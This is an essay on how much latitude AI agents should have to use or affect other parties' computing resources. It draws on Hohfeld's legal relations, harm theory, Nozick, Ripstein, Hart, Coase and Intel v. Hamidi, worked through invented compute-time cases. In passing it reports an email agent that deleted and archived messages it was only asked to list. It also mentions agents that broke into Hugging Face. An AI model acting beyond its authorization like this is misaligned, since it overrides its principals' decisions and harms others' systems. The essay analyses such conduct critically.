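# How much room AI agents should have to affect one another's resources and interests

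## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps for a person or an organisation, using tools such as web browsers, code editors and payment systems. Many run on systems that other people and their agents use at the same time. An agent that takes processor time, locks a file or sends a flood of requests to a service leaves less for everyone else. An agent's *latitude* is the range of actions affecting others that it may take without asking them, and the question is how wide that range should be. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked the same question about neighbours. One answer is that each party has a domain that others may not enter without consent, and the other is that interference is permissible when it does more good than harm.

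### Agents, principals, resources and interests

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a large language model as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools, and observes the result. A program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense. A layer of software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and may also pause for a human's approval. Reid and colleagues caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output we would call planning in a person, and does not imply understanding or intent.

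A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from agency law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents to do so. Software does not consent, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against equating the computer scientist's agent with the lawyer's. Computer security uses "principal" more broadly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, counts agents and services as principals, but this report uses the word only for people and organisations.

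A *resource* is anything that someone relies on and that an agent can use up, block or alter. Zhou and Zhang's examples include documents, credentials and operations on outside services. Processor time is the simplest example, because it can be counted and an hour used can't be recovered. A person has an *interest* in whatever makes her better or worse off. An action causes a *setback* when it worsens her interests, whether or not it touches anything of hers.

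Agents can set one another back without anyone intending it. A user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the operations, often after seeing intermediate results. As Zhou and Zhang point out, different paths to the same goal can draw on different resources and services, so the user may not know that the chosen path uses a machine somebody else needs. A sub-agent may also keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, and a retry may repeat an operation that had already succeeded. On a shared machine, both delay somebody else's work.

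Who can resolve such a collision depends on where it happens. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may run them all, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with nobody in charge. On a company's own cluster, an administrator can decide which agent gives way. Between organisations, agents can interact in ways that no single organisation's controls cover, and failures can result, so the parties need some rule about what each may do to the others.

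### Being able to act and being allowed to

*Technical permission* means that the system will not stop the action. *Authorization* means that someone entitled to allow the action has done so. An agent can easily have technical permission without authorization. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial research agent that may be able to write a valid request to a broker even though the limits on its authority forbid it to place orders. Giving the model the role of trader in its instructions does not change those limits.

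*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal test for this gap. It models a process as a network of states and possible actions, and separately records the powers each party holds. A party has an "illegitimate ability" when it can perform an action in the present state that none of its current powers covers. In the paper's example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them. When the broker goes bankrupt, that power lapses, but he still has the goods and can sell them. The model also detects the reverse mismatch, in which a creditor has seized the goods but the broker still has a duty to sell them. The paper is also concerned with AI agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

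Overstepping an authorization need not cost anyone anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a woman who asks her agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing she wanted. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent exceeded its scope all the same, whatever the outcome. (They also say that such conduct erodes trust, and a loss of trust may itself be a setback, so the example is less pure than it looks.)

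Authorization is also broader than instruction. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether the system allowed an action, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a user might give her agent standing authority to buy extra computing time but not want it to buy any tonight.

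All these examples concern an agent and its own principal. Third parties complicate the matter because a principal can authorize only what is hers to authorize. If Ana tells her agent to finish a job by any means, that does not authorize it to use Ben's machine. The definition of authorization depends on the word "entitled", and specifying who is entitled to what requires some legal concepts.

### Hohfeld's four relations

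The American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld supplied it in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). He complained that lawyers kept confusing legal relations with the physical and mental facts behind them. "Power", for instance, can mean a physical ability or a certain standing in law. Lawyers also used "right" loosely, for four distinct relations. Each relation holds between two parties and has a counterpart on the other side. The definitions in the table follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), with "liberty" in place of Hohfeld's "privilege".

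| Relation | Definition | Counterpart in the other party | Example with computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A has a claim that B do, or not do, something if and only if B has a duty to A to do, or not do, it | Duty | Ben has a claim that Ana not run jobs on his ten hours |
| Liberty | A has a liberty to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it | No claim that A refrain | Ben may run his job on those hours or leave them idle |
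| Power | A has a power if and only if A can alter A's own or another's relations of these four kinds | Liability, meaning exposure to such a change | Ben can lend Ana two hours, and she then has a liberty she lacked |
| Immunity | A has an immunity against B if and only if B cannot alter A's relations | Disability | Ana cannot make Ben's hours hers, even by editing the scheduler's records |

People most often confuse claims with liberties. Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, distinguishes them using the example of a shrimp salad. Its owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't agree to leave him alone while he tries. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who grips the dish so hard that he can't get at it doesn't wrong him either. The same is true of unassigned hours on a computing cluster that are open to whichever job arrives first. Ana and Ben each have a liberty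 to use the hours, but neither has a claim that the other keep off, so whoever comes late has no complaint. Hohfeld treats whether a liberty should come with protective claims as a question of justice and policy that the logic of the terms cannot answer.

Hohfeld distinguishes a legal power from the physical ability to exercise it and from the liberty to exercise it. A landowner who has promised one neighbour not to sell to a second can still make a valid sale to the second, though he breaks a duty by doing so. On Hohfeld's analysis, an agency relation includes a grant of powers from principal to agent. So a "yes" from Ben's agent counts as Ben's consent only if Ben gave the agent the power to lend his hours, and the agent's reply alone does not show that he did.

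Immunities also hold against particular parties. A neighbour cannot sell a debtor's goods, but a sheriff with the right court order can. Similarly, Ben may have an immunity against Ana over his allotment but not against the cluster's operator, who may have kept the power to reduce the allotment.

### The domain of discretion

*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) represents ownership as a long series of relations between persons, rather than as a relation between a person and a thing. A landowner, for example, has a separate claim against each other person to be asked before that person enters. *Supplement to Rights* (Wenar and Cruft, 2025) arranges the rights over a computer in two layers. A liberty and a claim govern use of the machine, while a power and an immunity govern changes to the liberty and the claim.

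From these parts one can build the notion that the rest of the discussion needs. A *domain of discretion* is a set of things or choices over which one party's decision settles what may be done, whatever others would gain by a different decision. Ben's ten hours form such a domain if he has

- a liberty to use them or leave them idle,
- a claim against everyone else that they keep off,
- a power to waive that claim, and
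- an immunity against anyone else's waiving it for him.

In *Property*, the philosopher David Schmidtz treats the claim to exclude others as central to ownership, and the rights to lend, sell or bequeath as outgrowths of it. An owner who cannot refuse others has only liberties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the purpose of rights was to give this kind of control. A right makes its holder "a small scale sovereign", as he is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*. Interest theorists disagree, because they think a right exists to make its holder better off, not to give its holder choices. The definition of a domain describes a structure and is compatible with both views. Having a domain does not permit every use of what is in it. The owner of a computer, for example, has no liberty to use it to break into somebody else's.

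*Interference* means using, altering or blocking something in another party's domain without consent, whether or not this causes a loss. Harmless trespass therefore counts as interference, but winning a customer from a rival does not, even though the rival suffers a setback. An *infringement* is any act against a right, and a *violation* is an unjustified infringement.

### The compute cases

Four invented cases show how these terms differ. The operator of a cluster has assigned ten hours of computing time tonight to Ana's agent and ten to Ben's. Ana's job needs twelve hours, and it is worth 100 to her if it finishes tonight and nothing otherwise. Ana's and Ben's gains and losses are measured on one scale so that they can be added, which is already a substantial assumption. The sum includes only Ana's and Ben's interests. The scheduler will accept whatever Ana's agent submits, so the agent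 always has technical permission.

In case 1, Ben needs only eight hours, and Ana's agent uses his two idle hours without asking. Ana gains 100 and Ben loses nothing. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

In case 2, Ben needs all ten hours, and losing two of them lowers his welfare by 30. The *net welfare gain* is the total gains to everyone affected minus the total losses, which here is 100 − 30 = 70.

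In Case 3, both agents are two hours short, and the last two hours are for sale on an open market. Ana's agent buys them, and Ben goes without the benefit of 30 they would have brought him. This is not a taking, because the seller consented and Ben had a liberty to buy the hours but no claim that Ana leave them to him. The net gain is again 70. The price does not affect it, because Ana pays what Ben saves and the seller receives the same from either.

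Case 4 is like case 2, except that Ana's agent can ask Ben, who would accept 40 for the two hours. If the agent asks and pays, Ana ends with 100 − 40 = 60 and Ben with 40 − 30 = 10. The total is still 70, since the payment only moves 40 from her to him. Any price between 30 and 100 would leave both better off.

The law can protect something like Ben's hours in two ways, a distinction Schmidtz takes from a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed. Under a *property rule*, others may take a thing only with the owner's consent. Under a *liability rule*, they may take it without consent if they pay compensation. (This sense of "liability" is unrelated to Hohfeld's.) In case 2, a liability rule would let Ana's agent take the hours and pay Ben 30, which would leave Ana 70 ahead and Ben where he started. A property rule would require the agent to ask Ben, who could settle for 40, hold out for 90 or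 refuse.

### Two answers

On the guaranteed-domain account, Ana's agent needs Ben's consent to use anything that is his to decide about. The ten hours are his, so the agent may not use them in case 1 or case 2, however much more Ana would gain than he would lose. It may buy the hours in case 3, because they lie outside Ben's domain. In case 4 it may have the two hours if it asks and he agrees. Someone who holds this view can still think the act in case 1 is far less serious than the act in case 2, and may allow that an emergency sometimes justifies an infringement, but not that a larger gain to Ana is enough by itself.

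On the net-welfare account, whether an act is permissible depends on its total effect on everyone's interests. Ana's agent may use Ben's hours in cases 1 and 2 and may buy the hours in case 3, because the total is positive in each case. In case 4 it may ask for the hours or take them without asking, since both yield 70. But taking is better if asking takes time, and asking may be better if users who lose hours without warning start to hoard them, because the harm from hoarding counts towards the total. Ben's refusal would matter only as evidence of what the hours are worth to him.

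| Case | Ana | Ben | Net | Permitted on the guaranteed-domain account | Permitted on the net-welfare account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: uses idle hours | +100 | 0 | +100 | No | Yes |
| 2: uses needed hours | +100 | −30 | +70 | No | Yes |
| 3: buys the last hours (price left out) | +100 | −30 | +70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4: asks and pays 40 | +60 | +10 | +70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4: takes without asking | +100 | −30 | +70 | No | Yes |

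The accounts differ on cases 1 and 2, and on case 4 if Ana's agent doesn't ask first. Their agreement on case 3 depends on the numbers. Suppose Ana's job were worth only 20, the hours had a fixed price of 10, and her agent got to them before Ben's did. The purchase would then cause a net loss of 10. On the net-welfare account, her agent should leave the hours to Ben, while on the guaranteed-domain account it may still buy them.

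Cases 2 and 3 involve the same gains and losses, so anyone who judges them differently must care about something other than their sum. Cases 1 and 2 involve the same interference, so anyone who would permit it in case 1 but forbid it in case 2 must give weight to Ben's loss.

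## Touching what belongs to another and making another worse off

Interference and setback can each occur without the other, as cases 1 and 3 show. Two people may agree on the facts of a case but judge it differently because one objects to the interference and the other to the setback.

### Interference without a setback

A standard example comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), in which he imagines letting himself into your home and napping in your bed while you are at the office. In the passage, which Spena (2010) quotes in *Harmless Rapes?*, he takes care to do no harm. His tools do not damage the lock. He wears lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, puts his own sheets over yours, and is too light to wear out the mattress. Your bed is unchanged when you come home, but he used it without asking you, and that decision was yours.

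Case 1 has the same structure, with Ben's two idle hours in place of the bed.

Ripstein denies that such acts look harmless only because they are rare. A cupful of solvent does a river little damage, but a thousand cupfuls may kill the fish. He argues that the nap in his example is not a small contribution to some larger harm, and is equally objectionable whether one person does it or many do. Spena adds that a thousand acts that each do no harm still do no harm in total.

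That reply is weaker for computing time, because an agent rarely knows that hours are idle and has to infer it from the queue. If the agent is wrong one time in twenty, and Ben loses 30 each time it is wrong, then he loses an average of 1.5 each time it takes hours that look idle, even though he usually loses nothing. In *Property and Half-Torts* (2007), the law professor Lee Anne Fennell separates risky acts from the harmful outcomes they sometimes produce, and many real versions of case 1 would be risky acts that happened to cause no harm. Still, if we stipulate that the agent knows the hours are idle, the interference remains without the risk.

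Another suggestion is that the harm is the distress the owner would feel on finding out. John Gardner and Stephen Shute, whose work Spena examines, think this gets the explanation backwards. Their example is the rape of an unconscious woman who never learns of it, which is plainly a grave wrong even though it leaves her experience unchanged. If the wrong consisted in the distress of victims who do find out, they would have nothing to be distressed about. The same reasoning applies to the nap, though it is far less serious. You would be upset because a stranger had been in your bed, so your being upset can't be what made it wrong.

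The philosopher David Owens holds that harmless trespass does affect an unusual kind of interest. He thinks people have a "permissive interest", roughly an interest in having the say over whether others may use their things, and that this does not reduce to an interest in comfort, knowledge or control over one's life. Property conventions serve that interest. Healey doubts that simply postulating such an interest can explain why the trespass is a wrong. Counting it as an interest also makes the terms less clear, because every interference is then a setback by definition, and we need a new word for what Ben suffers in case 2 but not in case 1.

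### A setback without interference

Suppose a baker opens opposite an older bakery and sells better bread for less. Within a year the older bakery loses half its customers and closes. Its owner may well have lost more than a burglar would have taken, but the new baker hasn't touched his oven, recipes or lease. The owner had a liberty to sell to those customers, but no claim that they buy from him or that a rival stay away. Ben is in the same position in case 3.

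John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that acts can hurt other people "without going the length of violating any of their constituted rights". He thought public opinion could rightly punish such acts, but the law should not.

How a rival wins customers can still matter. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court cites an older case in which a man berated a café's customers and potential customers with disparaging and racist remarks. The court treats this as interference with prospective economic relations, which is a ground for a lawsuit. The café loses customers, as the older bakery does to its competitor. The café's owners have no domain over those customers, but they may have a claim against someone who drives them off that way. Similarly, Ben would have a complaint in case 3 if Ana's agent had won the hours by jamming his connection to the market.

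### Harm in Mill and Feinberg

"Harm" could mean the interference, the setback or some combination of the two, and the choice matters because Mill's *harm principle* depends on it. Under this principle, power may rightly be exercised over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, includes conduct that merely risks harming others.

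The principle limits what society may do to its members, and does not directly govern how one member treats another. (The operator of a cluster, who writes rules for its users, is in something like society's position.) It also does not require society to stop every harm. Once conduct damages other people's interests, Mill says, whether stopping it would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion", so society could consider a ban on new bakeries and reject it. Disapproval alone does not open that discussion, because, as The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out, people who merely think your conduct foolish or wrong are not, for Mill, harmed by it.

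Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, complains that the literature gives many principles the same name, so an objection to one may miss the others. Duff and Marshall (2015) likewise find two different principles run together, one of them about preventing harm. If the state may forbid only acts that are themselves harmful, it must tolerate a trespasser's harmless nap in someone else's home. Gardner and Shute read the principle more loosely, so that the state may forbid a harmless act if leaving it legal would lead to harm. This might justify a ban on harmless trespass, since people would otherwise fear for their homes. Spena objects that this reading would let the state forbid far too much, because driving a car and sneezing without a tissue can also lead to harm.

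The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the most influential definition of harm in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (four volumes, 1980s). For the purposes of the harm principle, he counted something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and violates her rights. Feinberg grants that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but he excludes natural events from this definition because he says only human beings can "invade" an interest.

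On this definition, the nap is not a harm because it sets back nobody's interests, and the new bakery does no harm because it wrongs nobody. Ripstein concludes from cases like the nap that we should replace the harm principle with one on which restrictions are legitimate only if they secure people's independence from one another.

### Whether harm can explain rights

Feinberg's definition is open to the objection that it is circular. Suppose we say that Ana's agent may not take the hours in case 2 because that would harm Ben. He loses the same 30 hours in case 3, but that loss isn't a harm, because nobody wrongs him. Taking the hours in case 2 is a harm only because Ben already has a right to them, so the harm can't be the reason he has that right.

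Spena agrees that the harm principle needs a separate theory of which interests deserve protection, but says that every principle for limiting the criminal law needs one. He compares the harm principle to a compass rather than a detailed map. It still rules out some bans, since anyone who wants to ban conduct as immoral has to identify a person whose right it infringes. So the principle can limit the law without being the source of anyone's rights. That seems correct, but the objection still holds against anyone who hoped to derive rights from harm.

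That project has a better chance if it starts from setbacks, which we can identify without knowing who has a right to what. Rights would then protect the interests important enough to justify duties in others, as interest theorists of rights suppose, and the account would not be circular. But we can't identify those interests by the size of the setback, since Ben's loss is the same in cases 2 and 3 and most people would give him a claim only in case 2. The difference might lie in the long-run effects of each rule, or in the importance of having some things under one's own control.

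Spena drops the setback from the definition of harm and equates harm with the infringement of a right. The nap then counts as a harm, so Ripstein's objection to the harm principle no longer applies. The legal philosopher Antony Duff has warned that a harm principle will restrain little if "harm" covers every wrong that we see good reason to punish. Spena can answer that many immoral acts infringe nobody's rights. But his definition puts cases 1 and 2 in the same class and leaves no way to express what is worse about case 2.

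### Coase on reciprocal harm

All of this assumes that we can tell who is doing something to whom. The economist Ronald Coase questioned that assumption in his article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Running the machinery harms the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner. Coase considered the problem reciprocal because the two want to use adjoining places in incompatible ways, so one or the other will be worse off.

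Some invented numbers show why this is useful. Suppose the machinery earns the confectioner 50 a week and its noise costs the doctor 80 a week in lost patients. Stopping the machinery looks better than letting it run. But if the doctor could move his consulting room to the other side of the house for the equivalent of 20 a week, the cheapest solution would be for him to move and the machinery to keep running. A court that asked only who was making the noise would overlook that solution.

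Coase took the same view of causation. *Jefferson Meets Coase* (Claeys, 2008) cites Coase's discussion of a dispute between a man who lit fires and a neighbour whose wall kept the smoke from escaping. The judges held that only the man who lit the fires had caused the nuisance. Coase replied that this is true only "if we assume that the wall is the given factor".

The same point applies to computing time. If Ben refuses to give up his two hours in case 2, Ana is worse off by 100 than if he had agreed. Ben is worse off by 30 in case 3 in the same sense, because he too misses a benefit he never had. Anyone who counts Ben's missed benefit as a setback has to count Ana's as well.

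Ben's refusal would interfere with Ana only if she had a claim to the two hours. The hours are in Ben's domain, so Ana's agent would be using what is his, whereas Ben would only be keeping it. Each would lose something if the other got the hours, but that does not show that both have a claim to them or that neither does. An advocate of net welfare can reply that Ana ought to have a claim because the hours are worth more to her. That is a serious argument, but it is about who should have the claim.

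The difference also affects who pays. If the confectioner has a liberty to make noise, the doctor moves at his own expense and is 20 worse off. If the doctor has a claim to quiet, the confectioner must pay him between 20 and 50 to move, assuming they can bargain at little cost. The total cost is 20 either way. Coase recognised that courts face a question of this second kind, writing that their immediate concern is "who has the legal right to do what".

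Fennell finds a further asymmetry. She accepts that forbidding an activity and allowing it can both cause harm, but argues that the two harms are fundamentally different. If a court stops the machinery, the state forces a loss on the confectioner. If the court allows it, the doctor may still escape the noise by luck or by his own efforts, such as thickening a wall. The confectioner has only a liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to run a noisy machine, and no claim that the noise reach the doctor's ears.

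Claeys goes further and argues that a theory of natural rights explains the basic rules on trespass and nuisance better than the economic analysis that grew out of Coase's article. Even if he is right, an economist could still think some of those rules should change.

### Land, cars and e-mail

American courts treat harmless interference differently depending on what the trespasser touches. A landowner can sue a trespasser who has done no damage, so in principle you could sue Ripstein for his nap. A court might award you only *nominal damages*, a token sum in recognition of the wrong. An order forbidding future trespasses is harder to get, because the landowner ordinarily has to show that irreparable harm is likely.

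The owner of movable property, which lawyers call *chattels*, generally has to show a loss to recover damages for interference with it. If someone sits in your car and does it no harm, he may have committed a technical trespass, but you cannot recover even nominal damages. If he takes the car away from you altogether, you have a claim without proof of further damage. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, explains that the owner's privilege to use reasonable force to prevent harmless meddling is enough protection against it.

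*Intel v. Hamidi* applied this rule to computers. Kourosh Hamidi, a former engineer at the chipmaker Intel, sent six mass e-mails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 employee addresses, criticising the company's employment practices. He didn't breach any security barrier, and he took people off his list when they asked. But he sent another mailing six months after Intel demanded in writing that he stop, and he used different computers to evade its attempts to block him. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, waiving damages and asking for an order against further messages, which the lower courts granted.

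In *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*, the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, by four votes to three according to Samson. The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels unless it damages the computer system, impairs its functioning, or otherwise injures the owner's legal interest in it. Intel had lost staff time to reading the messages and trying to block them. But the messages had left its computers working as intended, much as an unpleasant letter may distress its reader without injuring the mailbox. The majority therefore held that Intel could not succeed by showing unwanted use of its system and a separate loss, because the loss had to be an injury to the system or to Intel's legal interest in it.

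The court distinguished cases where the traffic itself did the damage. In one, a program that searched automatically for a telephone company's authorization codes overloaded the system and kept some subscribers off the lines. In another, bulk e-mail took up disk space and processing power that an internet provider's customers then could not use. In two cases about programs that collected data from public websites, federal courts found a trespass partly because of the burden that would result if others did the same. That worry about accumulation does not apply to Ripstein's nap, but it is reasonable here because each request uses a little of a limited capacity.

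One dissent in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* objected that the majority had refused to protect Intel's interest in the integrity of its own system. A later case, described by the law firm Severson & Werson, gives that objection some force. The plaintiffs alleged that their opponents had copied files of their private legal and medical information without authority. They had no claim for trespass to chattels, because the copying left the files intact and usable. If the allegation was true, they had suffered both an interference and a setback to their privacy, but this branch of law does not protect privacy.

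*Hamidi* concerns only one ground for a lawsuit in one state, and other laws may cover such conduct. Statutes such as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbid unauthorized access to a computer, which makes permission the test. According to *Norms of Computer Trespass*, courts have disagreed about what makes access unauthorized. Some have applied these statutes to breaches of a website's terms of use, while others have limited them to harmful hacking. The essay proposes that the answer should depend on shared understandings of which kinds of access invade another person's private space.

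If courts applied *Hamidi* to the compute cases, Ben would probably have no claim in case 1, because his job ran as it would have anyway. Case 2 is closer to the bulk e-mail, because Ana's agent used processing power that Ben then lacked. He would also have to show that trespass to chattels protects his interest in hours allotted to him on somebody else's machine. Someone who believes in guaranteed domains can accept both results, because a court may refuse a remedy for a harmless infringement without holding that the act was permissible, and Ben may still lock his idle hours.

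The table applies the two distinctions to each case. A setback here means Ben is worse off than if Ana's agent had left the hours alone. The last column assumes that nothing justifies taking hours Ben has a claim to. A test that scored agents by the losses they cause would pass Ana's agent in case 1 and penalize it in case 3, and a test that scored them by authorization would do the reverse.

| Case | Interference with Ben's domain | Setback to Ben | Harm in Feinberg's sense |
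|---|---|---|---|
| 1: uses idle hours | Yes | No | No |
| 2: uses needed hours | Yes | Yes, 30 | Yes |
| 3: buys the last hours | No | Yes, 30 | No |
| 4: asks and pays 40 | No | No, he gains 10 | No |
| 4: takes without asking | Yes | Yes, 30 | Yes |

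## Guaranteed domains and what they must let others do

Ben has two hours of computing time that are worth 30 to him and 100 to Ana, yet on the guaranteed-domain account he may refuse to give them up. Defenders of that account must explain why his refusal should settle the matter. Robert Nozick appealed to the separateness of persons, Arthur Ripstein to a Kantian idea of independence, and H. L. A. Hart to what it is to have a right. Critics reject a premise in each argument. Even someone who accepts every premise faces a practical difficulty, because almost everything people do has some small effect on somebody else's body or property.

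### Nozick on the separateness of persons

Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he concluded that a legitimate state must limit itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract.

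He understood rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. Suppose five agents are about to take hours from five other users, and Ana's agent could stop them all by taking Ben's hours. If its goal were to minimize the number of takings, it should take Ben's hours. A side constraint forbids this because it limits what Ana's agent itself may do, regardless of what the other five are about to do.

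The argument for such constraints runs roughly as follows:

1. People are distinct individuals, each with a life of his or her own to lead.
2. Each can form an overall plan for that life and act on it, and this is how a life comes to have meaning.
3. When one person bears a loss so that others may gain, their gain does not make up for her loss.
4. To impose such a loss on her is to use her as a means to other people's ends.
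5. So there are things nobody may do to her without her consent, however much others would gain.

An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) puts most weight on the second step and holds that side constraints protect our capacity to form plans and act on them.

Critics usually accept the first three steps and deny the fourth. A utilitarian can agree that Ana's gain does nothing for Ben, but add that Ana is also a separate person with plans. If her agent leaves the hours alone, she misses a benefit of 100, and Ben's 30 does nothing for her. Nozick therefore needs a reason why taking from Ben is worse than leaving Ana without the benefit. David Sobel (2015), in *The Point of Self-Ownership*, lists this as an unresolved problem for such views. If it matters so much that nobody stops people from living as they choose, perhaps we should stop one person when that would protect five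 others.

The argument also rules out sacrificing one person for the group without distinguishing large sacrifices, such as a kidney, from small ones, such as a hair. An earlier article, Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012), traces many of the view's later difficulties to this gap.

### Ripstein on independence

Ripstein, who imagined the harmless nap in a stranger's bed, gives a different argument in *Force and Freedom* (2009), his reconstruction of Kant's legal and political philosophy. In outline:

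1. To choose a purpose, as opposed to merely wishing for something, a person must take up means that she has.
2. Her means are her own body and abilities, together with whatever outside things are rightfully hers.
3. She is independent if she, and nobody else, decides which purposes those means serve.
4. Someone who uses her means without her consent makes them serve a purpose she has not chosen. Someone who destroys them removes purposes she could have chosen.
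5. Everyone has the same claim to independence, so both acts wrong her, whatever good they do.

Independence in this sense is a relation between people and does not come in amounts. Ben is no more independent with ten hours than with five, as long as nobody else decides what his hours are for. The argument therefore fits case 1 better than Nozick's does, because Ana's agent decides what Ben's idle hours are for, even though he sacrifices nothing when it uses them. In case 3, Ana's purchase changes Ben's circumstances but not his means, so he has no complaint.

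Critics who think freedom includes having options deny the third premise. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a person too poor to buy a train ticket is unfree to travel, because someone will stop her if she boards without one. By the same reasoning, Ben is less free in case 3 if he can't afford the last two hours. Ripstein has a partial answer, since he thinks a Kantian state must tax its citizens to support the poor, who would otherwise depend on the goodwill of others. But then independence requires more than keeping out of one another's domains.

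Others will question "rightfully hers" in the second premise. Ripstein follows Kant in holding that only a public authority acting for everyone can conclusively settle what belongs to whom, because one person's claim to a thing puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone. The argument therefore explains what Ben can demand once the ten hours are his, but not why he should have ten. A similar doubt applies to arguments that start from *self-ownership*, the view that each person has rights over her own body like an owner's rights over a thing. Tadros (2020), in *Ownership and the Moral Significance of the Self*, thinks self-ownership is better understood as a conclusion of moral arguments than as their source.

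### Hart on control

Hart compared a right-holder to a small-scale sovereign in his 1970s work on Jeremy Bentham, where he described what full control over another person's duty includes. On the cluster, this control means that Ben can cancel Ana's duty to keep off his hours or leave it in force. If her agent breaks the duty, or is about to, he can enforce it or choose not to. He can also excuse her from paying compensation.

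Suppose Ana's duty lapsed if she stood to gain more than Ben would lose. His decision would then control nothing whenever they disagreed and she had more at stake. So if a right is a form of control, a larger gain to Ana can't be enough to end her duty, which is what gives Ben a guaranteed domain.

Hart had earlier argued, in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), that anyone who believes in moral rights at all must accept that people have at least one right of this kind by nature, an equal right to be free. He reasoned that a moral right gives its holder a special justification for limiting another person's freedom, and that nobody would need such a justification unless people had an equal right to be free. Hart did not claim that this right is absolute.

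Interest theorists deny that rights consist in control. A baby has a right not to be injured, though it can't waive or enforce anything, and most legal systems don't let an adult waive the law against killing her. Hart's account fits Ben's computing time better than it fits those cases, so a defender might limit the account to things people can sensibly lend, sell or give away.

Another critic can accept that rights give control but deny that the control is final. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a contributory conception, on which a right is an important reason that often decides a question but that other reasons can defeat. Ben's refusal would then count heavily against taking the hours, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it. Hart's picture is compatible with this, because a sovereign whom others overrule only in emergencies still controls most things. His picture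 explains who may waive and enforce a duty better than how strong the duty is.

### The paralysis objection

Self-ownership appeals to many libertarians because it makes a right's strength independent of what is at stake. Your spare kidney is yours, so a surgeon may not take it for somebody who needs it more, and nobody has to investigate how much you would miss it. Nozick wrote that the natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of "a penny or a pin" as violating the owner's rights.

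The same feature causes trouble for ordinary activities. Sobel imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on their skin, and the itch is never worse than annoying. But nobody consented to the pollutant, and a person who owns her skin has a right that others not irritate it. If the size of the harm makes no difference to the strength of the right, justifying one person's itch takes as much social good as justifying the taking of one person's kidney. A factory or an airline makes many people itch, so it would need an enormous benefit to justify operating. Most industry and transport, and perhaps most uses of fire, would be impermissible.

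Nozick recognised the problem and thought that such a result "would ill fit a picture of a free society". Sobel points out that this reaction is odd for someone who defines liberty as freedom to do whatever violates nobody's rights. On that definition, a ban on driving takes away no liberty, because nobody had a right to make other people itch. Nozick seems to have also cared about liberty in a more ordinary sense, in which people are free when they may do many worthwhile things.

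Risk makes the objection harder to answer. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (Railton, 2003), an essay first published in 1985, Peter Railton argues that theories of natural property rights in the tradition of John Locke forbid too much pollution and may also permit too much risk that never turns into damage. If only actual damage infringes a right, a man who stores explosives beside your house wrongs you only if they go off. But if every risk infringes a right, nobody may fly a plane over a house, because there is always a tiny chance that it will crash into it.

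Shared computer systems have the same structure. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with a different principal, use one network, and a request from any of them delays each of the others by a millisecond. If each principal has a claim that nobody slow her agent's traffic without her consent, each agent needs consent from 999 principals. Every pair of agents needs consent in both directions, so the network needs 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 consents. Adding one more agent would require another 2,000.

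A single refusal stops an agent. If each principal independently agrees 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all 999 agree is 0.999 to the power 999, or about 37 per cent. The agents can't even ask for consent over the network, because each request also delays everyone else.

A company that runs the network could make consent a condition of joining, so that 1,000 agreements would replace 999,000. This works well where someone controls entry. On public infrastructure, nobody may be able to require consent, and the traffic may slow the work of people who never joined. The objection also assumes that each principal has a claim against every delay, which someone who believes in guaranteed domains need not accept.

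### Thresholds for small effects

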